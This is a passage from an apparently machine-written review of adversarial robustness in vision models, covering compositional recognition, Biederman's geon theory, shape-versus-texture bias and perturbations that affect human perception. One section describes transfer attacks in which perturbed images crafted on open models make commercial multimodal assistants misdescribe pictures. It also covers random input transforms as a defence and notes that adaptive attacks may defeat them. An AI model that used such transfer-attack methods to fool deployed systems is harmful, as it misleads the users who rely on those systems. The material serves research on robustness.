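Bunzel found that adversarially trained networks were less accurate on clean images than ordinary networks of the same or a similar design, by an average of 7.6 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 8.5 on ImageNet. This complicates any comparison between robustness and compositional skill, because if adversarial training makes a network worse at recognising objects, it may also make it worse at describing how they fit together, even if composition has no direct effect on robustness.

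### Perturbed images and multimodal models

Most multimodal models use a vision network such as CLIP to turn an image into vectors, which a language model then takes as input. An attacker who causes errors in the vision network can therefore cause errors in the language model's output. Malik (2026), in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, found that models without a defence scored close to zero on perturbed images.

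Replacing the vision network with a robust one helped, but some robust networks worked much better than others. The most important factor was whether the network had been adversarially trained on a large collection of pictures paired with text. Scaling up adversarial training on pictures alone was not enough.

Malik also tested a defence that needs much less computation, which changes each picture at random before the model sees it. This raised the scores of undefended models from near zero to about the level of the robust ones, probably because the random changes disrupt a perturbation that depends on exact pixel values. Malik presents this as a defence against attackers who cannot see inside the system. It may not hold against an adaptive attack, in which someone who knows about the random changes looks for a perturbation that survives most of them.

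Companies keep the weights of their commercial models secret, which makes the models harder to attack directly. Attackers can instead develop a perturbation on models whose weights they have and hope it transfers, as some perturbations did between the digit classifiers of Szegedy and colleagues. *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (October 2026) shows that this still works on recent models. GPT-5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 all described a perturbed picture of a panda as a dog, and one of a pizza as elephants in their natural environment. The researchers used the ordinary browser versions of these models, so the attack worked despite the providers' own image processing.

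These are selected examples, so they show that the models can fail in this way but not how often. The elephants are particularly interesting because the models described a coherent scene, with animals in a suitable setting, rather than just mislabeling a pizza. A grammar with vulnerable part detectors could fail in the same way.

### Have better composers become harder to fool?

There is no good evidence that gains in compositional skill have made models robust to perturbations. Winoground scores under the strict rule rose from 8.0% for CLIP in 2022 to 69.8% for GPT-4.1 in 2025, and image generators made similarly large gains on GenEval. GPT-5 is newer than GPT-4.1 and presumably at least as good at combining objects and attributes, yet a perturbation can still make it mistake a panda for a dog, so compositional skill at this level does not make a model immune.

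It could still make attacks less likely to succeed. Testing this would require attacking a range of models under the same limit and comparing the success rates with the models' scores for binding and relations. No such study seems to exist. Success rates from separate papers are hard to compare because an attacker can compute gradients for an open model but has to rely on transfer for a closed one, so GPT-5 might look more robust than CLIP only because its weights are secret.

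Even a clear correlation would be hard to interpret. Newer models tend to be larger, learn from more data and process pictures differently, and any of these changes could improve both abilities. Adversarial training could have the opposite effect on the correlation, since it makes models more robust but tends to lower their accuracy on clean pictures.

Experiments that change one thing in a model give better evidence about causes, and so far the changes that improved robustness have not involved composition. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training produced robustness that ordinary training did not, even though it included no rule about parts. Malik's random changes to the input are clearer evidence because they leave the model's weights alone, so they cannot have taught it anything about how objects fit together. They still made the model much harder to fool with the attacks in that study. These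 results show that robustness can improve without better composition, but the experiments did not test whether better composition would also improve robustness.

Researchers could study that question using the training method of Yuksekgonul and colleagues. They could train two copies of CLIP on the same pictures, give only one of them the captions with rearranged words, and attack both. If the copy with better binding were also harder to fool, that would be the first direct evidence for Goertzel's remedy in a model of this kind. Finding no difference would be less informative, because Hsieh and colleagues found that this training improves composition much less than it first appeared to.

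## Comparisons with human perception

Goertzel uses people as proof that recognition by parts is robust, giving the example of a person who still sees the dog in an image after an adversarial perturbation. This assumes that people recognise objects by their parts and that such perturbations don't mislead them. Experiments only partly support these assumptions, and even if both were true, people might resist the perturbations for some other reason.

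### Biederman's theory of parts

Biederman (1987) proposed in *Recognition-by-Components* that people recognise an object by dividing it into simple volumes called geons, such as blocks, cylinders, wedges and cones. Each geon is the volume that a flat cross-section sweeps out as it moves along an axis. For example, a circle moving along a straight line makes a cylinder, and a circle that grows as it moves makes a cone.

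Four properties distinguish the geons. The edges of the cross-section are straight or curved. Its shape is highly symmetrical like a square, symmetrical only under reflection like a rectangle, or asymmetrical. As it moves, it keeps its size, grows, or grows and then shrinks. The axis is straight or curved. This makes

$$2 \times 3 \times 3 \times 2 = 36$$

geons. Biederman compared them to the roughly 44 speech sounds that make up all English words. The arrangement matters in both cases: an arc attached to the side of a cylinder makes a cup, but the same arc attached to the top makes a pail. The theory therefore resembles an image grammar with 36 basic parts and a set of spatial relations. Unlike Zhu and Mumford's parser, though, it assumes that people identify the parts from the bottom up, at least when they first recognise an isolated object.

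According to the theory, the visual system first extracts something like a line drawing. It divides the drawing where the outline bends sharply inwards, identifies the geon in each region, and compares the arrangement with those stored in memory. To identify a geon, it checks whether edges are straight, curved, parallel or symmetrical, and whether they meet at a point. A picture rarely shows these properties unless the object has them. A curved edge, for instance, looks straight only from a few unusual viewpoints. People also judge these properties quickly, but are slow and unreliable at telling a 12-centimetre line from a 14-centimetre one.

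Changing each pixel value by 4/255 will not bend a straight edge, which is a reason to expect recognition based on edges to be robust. But the argument depends on first finding the edges, and Biederman noted that no machine could yet do this as well as a person.

Much of the evidence comes from incomplete drawings. Macmillan's *Support for Biederman’s recognition-by-components theory* illustrates that people can recognise an aeroplane made of nine geons when a drawing shows only four or even two of them. Biederman also reports that erasing the corners of a drawing harms recognition more than erasing the same amount of line between corners. This fits Biederman's theory because corners help to identify geons. But corners also reveal a lot about the overall outline, so a theory without geons might predict the same result.

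Kubilius, Bracci and Op de Beeck (2016) found in *Deep Neural Networks as a Computational Model for Human Shape Sensitivity* that ordinary networks, trained only to recognise objects in photographs, became highly sensitive to the edge properties that Biederman considered important in human object recognition. Such training still leaves networks brittle, so sensitivity to these properties is not enough to make a classifier robust.

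### Shape and texture

Biederman expected colour and texture to play only a secondary role in recognising most objects. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018) tested people and networks on 1,280 pictures that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with elephant skin. People saw each picture for 300 milliseconds and chose one of 16 categories. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, 95.9% of people's answers matched the shape, compared with 42.9% for AlexNet, 31.2% for GoogLeNet, 22.1% for ResNet-50 and 17.2% for VGG-16. Answers that matched neither were common because many of the pictures were hard to recognise.

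The networks' preference for texture came largely from their training data. Geirhos and colleagues repainted the ImageNet photographs in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, so that texture no longer predicted the label. A ResNet-50 trained on these pictures chose the shape 81% of the time. It was also more accurate under nearly every distortion they tried, including noise and changes in contrast, but less accurate on blurred pictures. None of these distortions was designed to fool the network, so the improvement may not extend to adversarial perturbations.

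A preference for shape doesn't mean that a network uses the whole shape. In *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*, Doshi, Konkle and colleagues (2025) removed the misleading texture from the backgrounds of pictures used to test this preference. The networks' shape scores rose considerably, although neither the networks nor the objects had changed. A network can therefore score highly because texture influences it less, without being any better at recognising shape.

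### The arrangement of the whole

Baker and Elder (2022), in *Deep learning models fail to capture the configural nature of human shape*, tested more directly whether people and networks use the arrangement of parts. They cut animal silhouettes across the middle, flipped the bottom half and rejoined the halves. The resulting "Frankensteins" kept most of the local features but in the wrong places. These shapes confused people but not the networks, according to eeDesignIt's *Brightest AI Models Don't Match Human Visual Processing*. A person who only checked for a head, legs and a tail should have had little trouble, so people must also use the way the parts fit together.

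Doshi and colleagues cite evidence that distant parts of an object can change how people see and recognise a given part. This is compatible with a grammar, which records relations as well as parts, but harder to reconcile with a system that identifies each part separately before considering the whole. A parser with top-down predictions could produce the effect, but Biederman's bottom-up account does not explain it.

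The Frankenstein test has limits, since flipping half of a symmetrical shape changes nothing and a silhouette hides much of an object's structure. Doshi and colleagues therefore used a diffusion model to generate sets of 16 square tiles that form one animal in one order and a different animal in another, such as a wolf and an elephant. A network passes a pair only if it identifies both animals, choosing from nine categories each time, so random guessing would pass one pair in 81. They tested 86 networks on 72 pairs.

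| Network | What training rewarded | Pairs passed |
|---|---|---|
| SigLIP, ViT-B/16 | Matching pictures with captions | 77.78% |
| EVA-CLIP, G/14 | Matching pictures with captions | 77.78% |
| DINOv2, B/14 | Consistent descriptions of altered views | 61.11% |
| Supervised ViT-B/16 | Naming the object | 23.61% |
| ResNet-50 | Naming the object | 16.67% |
| BagNets | Naming the object | 1.38% to 5.5% |

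The best networks came close to the score of people who saw each picture for 750 milliseconds. High accuracy on ordinary photographs did not guarantee a high score. SigLIP passed more than three times as many pairs as the supervised transformer, although the two were almost equally accurate on ImageNet (74.96% and 76.35%). In DINOv2, the ability depended on comparing distant regions. When Doshi and colleagues restricted each patch in the middle layers to information from patches at most two steps away, the score fell sharply. Blocking information from nearby patches instead made little difference.

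*Contour Integration Underlies Human-Like Vision* (2025) tested how well people and models recognise objects from fragments of their outlines. People still got half the answers right with only 35% of the fragments left, while most models were barely better than chance. Some newer models came close to people, and GPT-4o's performance was almost indistinguishable from theirs. People may still represent some shapes differently from models. Pajot, Morfoisse and colleagues (2026), in *Can neural networks model the human perception of geometric shapes?*, describe earlier work suggesting that people also use a symbolic "language of geometry", which would be closer to a grammar.

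Adversarial training increased the networks' shape bias but did not improve their scores on the anagram test. Networks can therefore become more resistant to attack without getting better at using the arrangement of an object. This is indirect evidence against a version of Goertzel's Proposition 2 in which more robust networks have more complete decompositions, since the test, as Doshi and colleagues acknowledge, does not directly measure decomposition into parts. Networks with higher scores tended to be more robust to ordinary noise ($r = 0.81$), but such noise is a much weaker test than an attack, as Szegedy and colleagues had found with handwritten digits.

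### Perturbations that affect people

Researchers can't compute the gradient of a human brain, so they design perturbations on networks and test whether those perturbations also fool people. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018), Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues attacked ten networks together, after adding a layer that blurred each picture roughly as the eye does. The attack changed pixel values by up to 32 out of 255 levels, eight times the usual limit for ImageNet. Thirty-eight people saw pictures for 63 or 71 milliseconds and chose between two categories, such as cat and dog.

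*Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) estimates that people's error rate was 4 to 9 percentage points higher on the perturbed pictures than on pictures where the same perturbation was turned upside down. The upside-down perturbation has almost the same statistics, so a general loss of picture quality is unlikely to explain the difference.

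Elsayed and colleagues also asked people to choose between two categories when the picture belonged to neither. For example, people might have to label an aeroplane "cat" or "dog" after the attack had altered it to look like a dog to the networks. They chose the attacker's category more often than chance, so the perturbation must have carried some information about it, as Ilyas and colleagues would expect. But people with unlimited time generally still recognised the original object.

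Veerabadran and colleagues found that the alterations still influenced people without a time limit, though more weakly. They showed people two versions of the same picture, altered towards different categories, and asked which looked more like one of those categories. For example, people might be asked which of two omelettes looked more like a cat. With changes of 2 to 16 levels, people chose the version that the attack favoured about six percentage points more often than chance. At 2 levels, where guessing would give 50%, people chose it 52% of the time, while a network that had not been used to create the pictures chose it 85.3% of the time.

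People made few errors when they only had to name the object, even at 16 levels, so this is a bias rather than a failure of recognition.

### When the perturbation comes from a robust network

Perturbations from a different source can affect people much more. In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) generated these with adversarially trained versions of ResNet-50, whose features look more meaningful to people than those of ordinary networks. They showed people pictures for 200 milliseconds and offered nine categories, such as dog, bird and crab.

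The researchers limited the Euclidean length of each perturbation, with pixel values running from 0 to 1. At a length of 30, about 90% of people's answers no longer matched the original category. When the attack aimed at a particular category, people chose it about 60% of the time, compared with 11% for guessing. Perturbations of the same length from an ordinary network had almost no effect on people, nor did blending in part of a real picture from the target category. The disruption was much the same for viewing times from 100 to 800 milliseconds.

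A length of 30 is well below the typical distance of 130 between two ImageNet photographs, but it is not tiny. Spread over 150,528 values, it gives a typical change of

$$\frac{30}{\sqrt{150{,}528}} \approx 0.077$$

or about 20 out of 255 levels. The DeepFool changes that fooled GoogLeNet, at 0.2% of an image's length, were roughly 75 times smaller if pixel values are typically around 0.5.

| Source of the perturbation | Size of the change | Effect on people | Effect on networks |
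|---|---|---|---|
| Ten networks (Elsayed and colleagues) | Up to 32/255 per value | 4 to 9 points more errors after a brief glimpse | Two other networks fooled 57% to 89% of the time |
| Several networks (Veerabadran and colleagues) | Up to 2/255 per value | Intended choice 52% of the time, unlimited viewing | Intended choice 85.3% of the time |
| Ordinary ResNet-50 (Gaziv and colleagues) | Length 30, about 20/255 per value | Almost none | Ordinary networks fail at much smaller sizes |
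| Robust ResNet-50 (Gaziv and colleagues) | Length 30, about 20/255 per value | About 90% of answers change | Similar robust networks need about half the change |

In the last row, people appear only about twice as robust as the adversarially trained network. This factor may overstate people's advantage, because the attacker had direct access to a network of the same type but not to a human brain. An attack designed for human vision could need a smaller change.

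Whether people made mistakes in this experiment is also debatable. Human judgement is usually the standard for whether a change to an image should matter. If most viewers now see a bird, the altered picture may really be a picture of a bird. In that case, no classifier could both keep its original answers under perturbations of this size and agree with people. This would limit the robustness of any system meant to see as people do, including one built on a perfect grammar.

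### Guessing the machine's label

Fooling images raise a similar question, because people may see a resemblance to an object without believing they are looking at it. Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, showed 200 people 48 of the patterned images that Nguyen and colleagues had evolved to fool AlexNet. For each image, people guessed which of two labels AlexNet had given it, with the other label taken from another image. They were right 74% of the time, where chance was 50%. When people could choose from all 48 labels, AlexNet's label was among the five most popular choices for 63% of the images. People also did better than chance with images that looked like television static and with digits that an attack had altered.

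Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, replied that people were mostly making educated guesses from superficial features such as colour. People's agreement with the network varied a lot between images and fell to near chance when the researchers controlled which images and labels people saw. For example, people seldom chose the network's label if the alternatives also shared obvious features with the image. The original result is therefore weak evidence that people and networks recognise objects in the same way.

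Zhou and Firestone make a useful distinction between looking like something and appearing to be that thing. A cloud can look like a dog, but people don't mistake it for one. A standard classifier cannot represent this difference. A grammar could, but so might a classifier with a good "none of these" category, even one that didn't represent parts.

### Why people are harder to fool

People are much harder to fool than ordinary networks, but the experiments don't establish that recognising parts is the reason. Some of the protection may come from the eye. Zhou and Firestone point out that many perturbations are too faint for people to see, and some are too small to change any pixel on a monitor. Such perturbations never reach whatever system identifies the parts.

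Veerabadran and colleagues suggest several deeper differences between people and networks. People learn from richer experience than collections of photographs, and they use vision for many tasks besides naming objects. They also represent depth and represent objects separately, and their brains have many feedback connections. In earlier studies, networks that gained some of these properties became more robust. Separate representations of objects come closest to Goertzel's proposal, and feedback could serve as a parser's top-down predictions. Elsayed and colleagues suspect that feedback protects people when they have time to look. They also allow that people may be just as vulnerable to some other perturbation that nobody knows how to find.

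Biederman's theory suggests a way to separate these explanations. He thought people recognise materials such as sand and snow mainly by colour and texture, because materials have no fixed parts. If recognising parts protects people from perturbations, a perturbation should bias choices between sand and snow more than choices between a chair and a clock, provided the pairs are equally easy to tell apart without it. If the bias were equally small for both pairs, the protection would probably come from something other than parts.
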